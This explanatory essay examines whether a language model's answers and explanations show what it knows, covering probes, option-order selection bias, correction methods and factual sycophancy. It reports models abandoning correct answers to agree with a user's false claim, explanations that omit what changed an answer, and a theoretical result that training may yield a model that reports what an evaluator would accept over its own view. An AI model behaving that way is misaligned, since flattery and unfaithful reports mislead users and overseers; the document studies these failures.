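# Whether a language model's answers and explanations show what it knows

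## What an answer is, and what it would mean for a model to know

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer passage. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build assistants on these programs, and people treat the assistants' replies roughly as they would a well-read person's. They take a right answer as a sign that the model knows the subject, and its explanation as an account of how it reached the answer.

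Both assumptions are open to doubt. Models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options or the user mentions a belief about the question, though neither changes the facts. Their explanations often omit whatever changed the answer. One response is to stop asking models what they know and measure it instead, for example by reading the numbers a model computes internally. Whether that is an improvement depends on what an answer can show, which in turn depends on how a model produces answers and what "knowing" could mean for such a program.

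### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the user's text, the prompt, into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers that recalculate them. In every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example prompt "New Orleans is in" in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model predicts the next word using only the final layer's activations at the last token, "in", so any information that affects the prediction has to reach those activations.

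The model uses these activations to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and "aardvark" a very low one. When only two answers are possible, such as YES and NO, the answer margin is the difference between their logits, and the model's preferred answer changes when the margin crosses zero. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions it was given, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. Its margin always favored YES but tended to be larger when YES was correct.

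To turn probabilities into an answer, the software has to pick a token, append it to the text and run the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. Sampling can give different answers to the same question. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but it can miss the most probable answer because the most probable first token may not begin that answer. Suppose "The" has probability 0.4 as a first token and is followed by one of ten equally probable company names, while "Volvo" has probability 0.3 and completes the answer. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends on an answer with a probability of only 0.04. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out*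 that a model can therefore generate a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a right one.

Training sets the parameters, the fixed numbers that govern all these calculations. In pre-training, developers run the model on a very large collection of text and adjust the parameters slightly after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. In its best-known form, the model generates several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely, usually with the help of a second model trained to predict the ratings. Developers also use automatic checks, for instance on mathematics problems. None of this rewards knowledge directly. Pre-training rewards predicting what people wrote, and human ratings reward what raters liked, including any mistakes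 they share.

Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the final answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The model computes everything that follows from the text so far, including this reasoning, so a chance difference in sampling early on can affect the answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured the size of this effect in two models. For each case, such as whether a certain player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, they sampled five separate stretches of reasoning and asked several times for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which stretch of reasoning the model had written.

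### Three senses of knowing

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, but nearly all require more than a correct answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions from epistemology and works out what each would require of a language model. One defines knowledge as true belief, where a belief has to fit with everything it implies. Another adds a justification. A third requires that the belief arise from an intellectual virtue, which for a model would mean a cause that aims only at truth. A fourth, pragmatic definition counts a true belief as knowledge if it supports correct predictions on relevant matters. The fifth treats knowledge as basic and not open to analysis.

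Whether the same answers count as knowledge can depend on which of these definitions is used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the strict true-belief definition. It meets the pragmatic definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is almost always right, and it passes the justification test because it could give correct reasons step by step. The researchers also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that the models of the day did not know anything and 11% said that they did; among the computer scientists, the figures were 31% and 34%. Majorities of both groups agreed with the virtue definition,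 which is hard to apply using only a model's answers because it depends on what caused the belief.

The definitions do agree in excluding lucky guesses. Ernest Sosa similarly distinguishes success through competence from success by luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and it classes their successes as luck. But a wrong explanation doesn't establish luck, because a system can misdescribe a mechanism that is reliable, just as most people who can ride a bicycle give a poor account of how they steer it.

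Experiments on language models need something narrower than these definitions, and three senses of "know" cover most of what researchers test.

In the behavioural sense, a model knows a fact if it keeps giving the right answer when the question changes in ways that do not bear on the truth. This idea comes from dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways in actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the proposition were true. A disposition covers circumstances that never arise, so a single answer is only a sample of it.

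A model knows a fact in the encoded sense if a specified method can recover the right answer from its activations. The usual method is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Any claim that a model knows something in this sense has to name the method, because a more powerful classifier will recover more and may compute part of the answer itself.

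The used sense also requires that the encoded information help produce the answer. The natural test is to intervene on that information. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which a model judged whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, while the experimenters shifted the activations that seemed to encode "true" toward those that seemed to encode "false". If such shifts systematically make the model's judgements worse, that is evidence that the model relies on the information.

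The three can differ on a single question. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. But a probe on its activations ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong candidates, so the model had the answer in the encoded sense even though it did not give it.

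Imagine another model that has no information about the bus and copies a company name out of the question. It answers "Volvo" and is right by luck. It would stay right through many rewordings that kept the word "Volvo", and would fail only when the question left the word out, as in "Who makes the B58 bus?" How much a behavioural test shows therefore depends on which variations it includes. Finally, suppose that a probe finds the manufacturer in the activations of a model that answers "Volvo", but changing those activations never changes the answer, because the model still copies the name from the question. This model has the information but doesn't use it to answer.

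Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, which could guide how strict the encoded and used senses should be. Each is a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on subjects where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that negating a statement reverses the verdict and rephrasing it does not. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output. Accuracy alone is too weak a standard because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, coincide with truth on any practical set of test statements. Herrmann and Levinstein also address the common objection that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts text. They reply that we can't infer how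 a system works from the goal that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce.

They looked inside the model because they thought its behaviour gave too little evidence of what it believes. You can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick happens, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that a model would care. Smolin and Wilder have since weakened this argument. They asked nine models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three fields (kidney disease screening, Werewolf games and the results of social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number from some of the responses, interpreted it as the model's degree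 of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that these models behave as if they had beliefs, at least about yes-or-no matters of this kind, but it is not evidence of knowledge, since a model can be thoroughly consistent and wrong.

### How far an answer is evidence

Whichever sense one has in mind, an answer supports the claim that the model knows only if the answer is more probable when the model knows than when it does not. This is an instance of a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents the evaluation of hypotheses as a matter of how likely they make the evidence, with Bayes' theorem as the link. In terms of odds the theorem is short:

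likelihood ratio = P(answer if the model knows) ÷ P(answer if it does not)

odds of knowledge after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% chance of knowing the answer to a question with four options. It answers correctly 95% of the time if it knows, allowing for slips, and 25% of the time if it doesn't know and picks at random. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.25, or 3.8, and raises the probability that the model knows from 50% to 79%.

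Suppose next that the user has already named the right option, and that a model without the knowledge would then choose it 70% of the time. The model gives the same correct answer as before, but the ratio is now 0.95 ÷ 0.70, about 1.4, and the probability rises only to 58%. The answer is weaker evidence because the model could more easily have produced it without the knowledge.

The same calculation applies to wrong answers. In the plain case, a model that knows is wrong 5% of the time and an ignorant one 75%, so a wrong answer lowers the probability that the model knows to about 6%. If the user instead suggests a wrong option, a model that knows the answer might accept it 40% of the time. An ignorant model might accept it 70% of the time and spread the rest of its answers evenly over the other three options, so it would be wrong 90% of the time. The probability that the model knows would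 then be 31% after a wrong answer. The model that always answered YES is the limiting case. Its answers would have been the same whatever its activations contained about the logic, so the ratio is exactly one, and its 600 wrong answers are no evidence of ignorance in the encoded sense.

The starting odds are an assumption, and some statisticians would rather do without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, the view that one should report only whether the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where the likelihoods are objective. A likelihoodist would stop at 3.8 and 1.4. In practice, though, the probability that an ignorant model answers correctly is a weaker point than the starting odds, because nobody can look it up. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a score that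 tries to capture something like it. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the score compares the chance that a model generates "Paris" when the prompt specifies both France and the capital relation with the chance when one of the two is missing, then takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. A model that produces "Paris" whenever France comes up gains little from the comparison in which the capital relation is missing. The score therefore discounts answers the model would have given anyway, although it compares prompts and not a model that knows the fact with one that doesn't.

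Asking the question again with the options in a different order can also help. If the model answers correctly in four different orders, and an ignorant model would guess afresh each time, the probability that the model knows the answer rises above 99%. But if an ignorant model would choose one option for its content, perhaps because the name is familiar, and stick to it, the probability stays at about 77%, the same as after one correct answer. This is because reordering the options only reveals a preference for a position.

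### The argument for measuring instead of asking

These considerations lead to an argument that much of the research in this area supports, disputes or takes for granted:

1. An answer is evidence of knowledge only so far as it would be less likely without the knowledge.
2. Models' answers move with the order of the options and with the user's stated belief, while the truth stays fixed.
3. Models' explanations often do not reveal that this has happened.
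4. So an answer and its explanation cannot by themselves separate knowledge from its absence.
5. Measurements that do not take the model's word escape these faults.
6. So one should measure models rather than ask them.

Premise 1 restates the likelihood ratio. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about experiments. The step to premise 4 is weaker than it looks and depends a good deal on the size of the effects. In the example with the helpful user, the correct answer still raised the probability from 50% to 58%. Premise 4 follows easily if it means that one answer does not settle the matter, but not if it means that answers are worthless as evidence. It is also unclear what "by themselves" excludes, since a set of answers under deliberately varied conditions is still a set of answers.

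A theoretical result gives premise 4 some independent support. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which reports what the system itself takes to be most probable. They consider developers who reward answers that an evaluator judges to be right. In one example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is accurate, a system that reports its own best judgement and one that predicts what the engineer would say would do equally well in training. They would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce the second kind of system if it does not favour any one of several equally capable systems and the evaluator would err somewhere outside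 the training data. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, a fully capable system will be of the second kind. The theorem concerns idealised systems that respond optimally to every change in their environment, and in the first case it establishes only a possibility, without estimating how often real training goes wrong. But it identifies a kind of model whose good answers on everything people can check would be no evidence of whether it reports its own view elsewhere.

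Premise 5 has a similar problem. Researchers train probes on statements whose truth they already know. The people who labeled those statements would accept the true ones and reject the false ones, so a probe may have learned to detect either truth or what those people would accept. This is the same ambiguity that made the model's words unreliable, and using a probe instead does not remove it.

Asking can be a way of measuring, so the contrast in premise 6 is also less sharp than it sounds. Smolin and Wilder compared the belief they inferred from all of a model's other responses with its reply to one plain request for a probability. That single reply gave over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but was a much poorer guide for weak ones. If the result holds up, the case against asking is strongest for less capable models. But their prompts varied only the form of the question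 and the stakes of the decision. They did not include a user with an opinion about the answer, the condition that greatly weakened the worked example.

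## Answers that change with the order and labels of the options

An experimenter can test premise 2 by asking a model a multiple-choice question, shuffling the options and asking again. Shuffling doesn't change the question, so a model whose answer expresses knowledge should choose the same option both times, whatever its position or letter. Let f(q, π) be the option a model chooses for question q when the options appear in order π. The model is invariant on q if f(q, π) is the same for every π. The test only suits questions whose options can be reordered without changing their meaning, which rules out options such as "all of the above".

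*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a failure by Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The model was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered A, which was heat. The experimenters then rotated the options three times, so that A stood for electrical, solar and light in turn, and the model answered A every time. The content still influenced the model, since "heat" kept 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability in the three rotated versions. Practically all the rest went to the option at A.

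Researchers call this selection bias, a tendency to choose certain labels or positions regardless of the options' content. The main measures are the flip rate and skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the order changes. Skew means that the model chooses some letters more often than others, or is more accurate when the correct answer has certain letters.

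### Moving the correct answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, they rearranged the options in MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question in 57 subjects, so that the correct answer always had the same letter. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score varied less, from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Llama 30B by 14 points on the original exam but lost to it by 3 when all the correct answers were at A.

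These swings occur because the models favor some letters over others. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. A model that favors A can get a question right just because the correct answer is at A.

Because A normally comes first, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues computed a model's recall for each letter, meaning the share it got right of the questions whose correct answer had that letter. They measured skew as the standard deviation of the four recalls. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the skew was 5.5 points. It hardly changed (5.1) when they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that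 the main cause of the skew is a preference for labels. Preferences for position seemed weaker and less regular, though some models, including Llama 30B, stayed clearly biased without any letters.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, instead found that the order of the options usually mattered more than their letters for the three strongest models they tested, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. They either reversed the letters and left the options in place, or reversed the options and kept each one's letter, then counted how many answers changed. For those three models, reversing the order changed more answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed 19% of its answers when the letters were reversed and 32% when the order was reversed. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also found that position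 mattered more than labels on a set of legal questions.

This disagreement may come partly from the measures. A spread of recalls reflects only changes that favour one letter over the others, whereas Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes in opposite directions that cancel out in the spread.

### Separating the label from the content

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, that does not need to settle the dispute. It treats the probability that a model gives a label as the product of two preferences:

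P(label) ∝ preference for the label × preference for the option it carries

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The first factor includes any preference for position, because each letter always appears in the same position.

Take a question with two options, X and Y. When A holds X, the model gives A 70% and B 30%. When the options trade places and A holds Y, it gives A 60% and B 40%. It answers A both times, so it has chosen X once and Y once. In terms of odds:

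0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33 = label odds × content odds

0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50 = label odds ÷ content odds

The label odds compare A with B, and the content odds compare X with Y. Multiplying the two lines cancels the content odds and leaves the square of the label odds, 3.5, so the label odds are 1.87, a preference of about 65% for A. Dividing the first line by the second gives the square of the content odds, 1.56, so the content odds are 1.25, a preference of about 55% for X. The model's preference for X is so slight that it favors whichever option is labeled A. The small model in the previous section that answered YES to every logic question had a similar fixed preference, for a word instead of a letter.

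Estimating a model's label preferences for every question means running each one with the options in several orders. PriDe avoids most of these runs by estimating the preferences on a small sample, for example 5% of the questions. It then divides the average preference out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions, which need only one run each.

The calculation assumes that the model's preference for a letter does not depend on which option carries it, and that its preference for an option does not depend on the order. Two options in two orders cannot test this, because two observations always fit two unknowns exactly. Four options in four rotations give twelve independent numbers for six unknowns, so a bad fit would show. Using one average for all questions also assumes that the label preference is about the same for every question.

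If that second assumption fails, the correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model's average preference for A is 65%, but it has no label preference on one particular question. It gives the right answer, A, a probability of 60%. Dividing out the average preference lowers this to about 45%.

A model's preference for a position or label can vary with the questions and the prompt. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a model that compared pairs of political statements in both orders. It favoured the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points in one set of questions and had almost no overall preference in another, although about 9% of its choices changed in both sets when the statements were swapped. Zheng and colleagues found that example questions in the prompt could turn Llama 30B's tendency to avoid the label C into a preference for it. They also found that accuracy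 fell slightly when they applied an estimate of label preference from one subject to a very different one, and they advise making a new estimate when the subject changes.

The alternative is permutation averaging, which means asking each question with its options in several orders and averaging each option's probability. In the two-option case, the average for X is 55%, halfway between 70% and 40%. Averaging would also have given "heat" as the answer to the radiator question, because "heat" had the highest probability in the original order and at least 32% in every other order, while each rival got a large share only when it was at A. Four options have 24 possible orders, so researchers often use only the four rotations, which put each option at each letter once.

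Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested this on two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Averaging over the four rotations raised accuracy on 1,200 questions from 49.4% to 54.8% in the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% in the larger. But rotation leaves each option with the same neighbours. When Khan and colleagues averaged over the four rotations of the reversed order instead, the chosen option still differed on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

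Many companies offer models that return only text, without probabilities. The probabilities can still be estimated by sampling, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 answers to a question, but asking the question with its options in four orders is much cheaper. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes reordering as the only workable remedy for these models.

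### Larger models, other languages and reasoning

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Zheng and colleagues' experiment of moving the correct answer, using newer models that ranged from Qwen3 1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured the gap between each model's accuracy with the correct answer in the best position and in the worst. The table gives this gap in percentage points, first for direct answers in English and then for five languages with a prompt to think step by step.

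| Model | English, direct | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
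| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that greater scale substantially reduces the bias. The smallest model was substantially more biased than the rest, but above 1.7 billion parameters the bias did not fall steadily with size. With direct answers, DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had a wider gap than Qwen3 8B. The benefit of a chain of thought is clearer. In English it narrowed the gap for every Qwen3 model and for DeepSeek-V4, though not for DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues saw little benefit in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose skew fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points when it reasoned first. The skew rose slightly when they told the model that the options were in random order.

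A small gap in English doesn't mean a model will have a small gap in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Adding five worked examples without reasoning to the prompt also widened the gap, from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3 1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Miles Turpin and colleagues had earlier used this kind of influence, making A the correct answer in every example to see whether models' explanations would mention the pattern.

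Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, where the models reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became nearly the same at every position, and V4's was already close to uniform without thinking mode. Li and colleagues call such models almost immune to position bias. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one family of models and from average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that when a Llama model reasoned before answering, it stopped favouring particular letters but changed its answers almost as often as before. Its spread of recalls dropped from 5.56 to 0.81, while its flip rate only went from 54.7% to 53.3%.

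### Single questions behind a stable average

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six current language models 1,700 questions from a graduate-level exam and a law exam, with each question's options in eight different orders. They mostly set the reasoning effort to low. No model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 percentage points between orders. Yet when they reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 170 questions. It went from right to wrong on 56, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52, for a net gain of six correct answers. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers, for a net gain of 26.

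A model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes would occur without reordering. To measure this, Song and colleagues also sent each question eight times in its original order. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer all eight times on 82% of the questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 42%. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with more than one answer by 2 to 7 percentage points above this baseline. Most of the instability would therefore have appeared without reordering, and a study that compares two orders without repeating either one will overstate the effect of order.

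The results were different for Jev, a proprietary model from TypeSafe that assigns probabilities directly to a supplied list of options and writes no text. Jev gave more than one answer to identical requests on about 15% of the questions. Reordering the options increased that share by another 26 percentage points, although Jev's accuracy varied by less than two points.

High accuracy can also hide order effects, because it leaves little room for accuracy to vary with position. If a model averages 97% over four positions, its accuracy at the worst one must be at least 88%, however much it relies on position for the few hard questions. In the study by Song and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol kept 89% of its initially correct answers through all eight orders. It kept 98.4% on the 487 questions that every model had answered correctly at first, which were presumably easier, so an exam made up of questions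 like those would have shown almost no order effect.

The argument about measuring and asking concerns a model's answers to individual questions. If the model's average score stays steady when the options are reordered, selection bias does not distort the score much, but the model might still change its answer to a particular question.

### Close options and weak preferences

A model may know something about a question and still change its answer when the options are reordered. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, argue that order matters mainly when a model is undecided between its top two or three options. They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on the most and least favourable order for each question, using the correct answer to choose those orders. In abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 80% with the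 most favourable orders and 27% with the least favourable, compared with 57% in the original order. This test is much harsher than a random shuffle because every question that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others counts as right in the higher score and wrong in the lower one.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because neither model's output included its confidence. Models were more sensitive to order on exams where they made more errors. InstructGPT also changed its answer on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 did. Many of these questions had near-synonyms among the leading options. For example, one asked what most items in shops are even when on sale, and its leading options included "overpriced" and "expensive". For over 94% of the affected questions, the models' output also stated that more than one option could be a highly probable answer. That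 figure should be compared with the one for questions whose answers never changed, since a model might give this response to almost any question.

Later work that measures the model's probabilities supports the explanation more directly. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave Qwen3 8B questions with 20 options. On 83% of the questions in one data set and 93% in another, the model put 99.9% of its probability on its top three options. When shuffling the options changed the answer, at least one of the two answers was among those three in at least 90% of cases, and changes were more frequent where the model was less certain. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, usually to the model's second choice. However, averaging over rotations also changed some confident answers, which does not fit the explanation.

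So Pezeshkpour and Hruschka seem to be right about most cases, which limits what a changed answer can show. A model that has narrowed 20 options to two isn't ignorant, because it has useful information about the question. But the same uncertainty weakens the evidence from a single unchanged answer. If the letter decides between the last two options, a correct choice is very little evidence of which one the model favours. In the behavioural sense, it knows only that the answer is one of the two.

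### First tokens and written answers

Many studies take a model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D is most probable as its first token, without reading what the model writes. This takes little compute, but assistants often begin with something other than one of these letters. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested a Gemma model that usually began by repeating the word "Answer", even though the prompt asked for a single letter. On 57% of MMLU questions, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the answer the model went on to write. The model's accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first-token probability and 50.8% when scored by its written answers.

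The written answers also changed less when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. They computed the entropy of each question's answers across several shuffles, which is zero if the answers are all the same and one bit if they split evenly between two options. The average for Gemma 7B was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written ones, and for Llama 2 7B it was 1.04 and 0.68. Mistral 7B, whose first-token and written answers disagreed only 10% of the time, averaged 0.52 for both. In Gemma and Llama, the written answers were also less skewed than first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

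First-token scoring therefore exaggerates selection bias in some assistants, and older results obtained with it should be given somewhat less weight. It does not create the whole effect, however. An entropy of 0.5 or 0.6 is still considerable inconsistency, and Song and colleagues found small order effects in the selections that current models returned.

### Consistent answers that are wrong or uninformed

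A model that answers consistently may still not know the answer. Song and colleagues repeated 1,700 questions with the options in their original order. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, one of the open imitations of Jev they tested, chose the same option every time it saw a question, but it was wrong on 887 of the questions. Reordering the options is a stricter test than repetition, but a model that has learned a common misconception will pass it and still be wrong. Permutation averaging cannot help with such a question, because the model doesn't choose the right answer in any order. On the law exam, Jev's answer changed across the eight orders on about 40% of the questions, and on over half of those it was wrong in all eight.

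A consistent answer can also be right for reasons that have little to do with the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* showed three models only the four options from each of 400 legal items, and moved the correct option through all four positions. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position and picked the correct option about half the time wherever it appeared, compared with 25% by chance. Legal knowledge may explain some of this accuracy, since a model can sometimes recognise a false statement of law without seeing the question. Differences in style may also contribute, such as more careful wording in the correct option.

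If an ignorant model would be right half the time instead of a quarter, the 79% in the previous section's worked example falls to about 66%. Reordering the options does not reveal a preference for an option's content, so the experimenter has to make a different change, such as removing the question or rewriting the wrong options.

### Questions without a correct answer

Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to find out what a model values or prefers. If the model gives two conflicting answers to such a question, there is no answer key to show which one was the mistake, or whether the model had any preference at all.

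*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B nearly always kept their choice. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed it on nearly half of the pairs for which the study counted a winner. Using both orders cancels the position bias in the totals, but each reversal counts as a tie and pulls the attribute's score toward 50%. A score near 50% can mean that a model weighs the two attributes equally or that it mostly chose by position.

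The effect can be small. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five policy options in crisis scenarios. Claude chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. With so many answers the difference is statistically significant, but it is very unlikely to change a conclusion about what the model tends to recommend.

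Other arbitrary choices, such as the decoding method, can also change the results of such a survey. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four open models 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. He compared their answers with national averages using the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Between human populations, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering differed from the American average by 0.022 when its answers were sampled, about as much as one Western country differs from another. With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran.

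## Answers that move toward the user's stated belief

Unlike the order of the options, a user's opinion might give a model information about the question, because people who volunteer an answer are often right. When a model changes its answer after a user writes "I believe the answer is B", it may be making a mistake or responding sensibly to that information, and we can't tell which from the changed answer alone.

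Sycophancy is the general name for a model's excessive agreement with what users believe or want to hear. Factual sycophancy is a shift toward a user's false claim, measured against the answer the model gives without that claim. Agreement alone does not qualify, since a model may have made the same mistake anyway. The standard design therefore uses two prompts that differ only in whether they contain the claim. For a question q and a wrong option w:

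shift = P(model answers w | q, and the user claims w) − P(model answers w | q)

If a model chooses an answer 20% of the time when the user states no belief and 50% of the time when the user says that answer is correct, it agrees with the user half the time, but the user's statement raises the rate by only 30 percentage points.

Pairing the prompts also shows how many correct answers a model gives up and whether they become wrong or uncertain. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches to DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao models, which could also answer "uncertain". When the user stated the wrong answer, accuracy never fell by more than 5.2 percentage points. But DeepSeek without reasoning gave up about 30% of its initially correct answers: 12.1% became wrong and 18.4% became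 uncertain. Since accuracy fell so little, many answers that weren't correct at first must have become correct, which is odd when the user has just endorsed the wrong one. Some of these changes may be the random variation between identical requests that Song and colleagues found when they studied reordering, so a careful experiment should also repeat the neutral prompt.

In this study, reasoning before answering made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to change "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer. Qwen switched to the user's wrong answer in 56.1% of the cases where it had started out uncertain.

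*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) appends a nudge toward an answer or away from it and compares the two results, with no neutral prompt. The score is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio, the rate at which the model gives the answer when nudged toward it divided by the rate when nudged away. A score of 0.3 means that the model gives the answer twice as often when nudged toward it. The method works for moral and political questions because it needs no answer key, but it can't show which nudge moved the model. The ratio also becomes enormous when the lower rate is zero. The highest score in the study, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, means that the model chose a response about 93% of the time when nudged toward it and never when nudged away.

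### Early findings and the role of human ratings

Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in 2022 with multiple-choice questions from users who first described themselves and their views on subjects such as politics or philosophy. The models' answers tended to match those views. Few of these questions have an agreed answer, so a match did not show that a model had abandoned something it knew. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used clearly false statements that models rejected when the user gave no opinion. When the user agreed with a statement, all the models tended to agree too.

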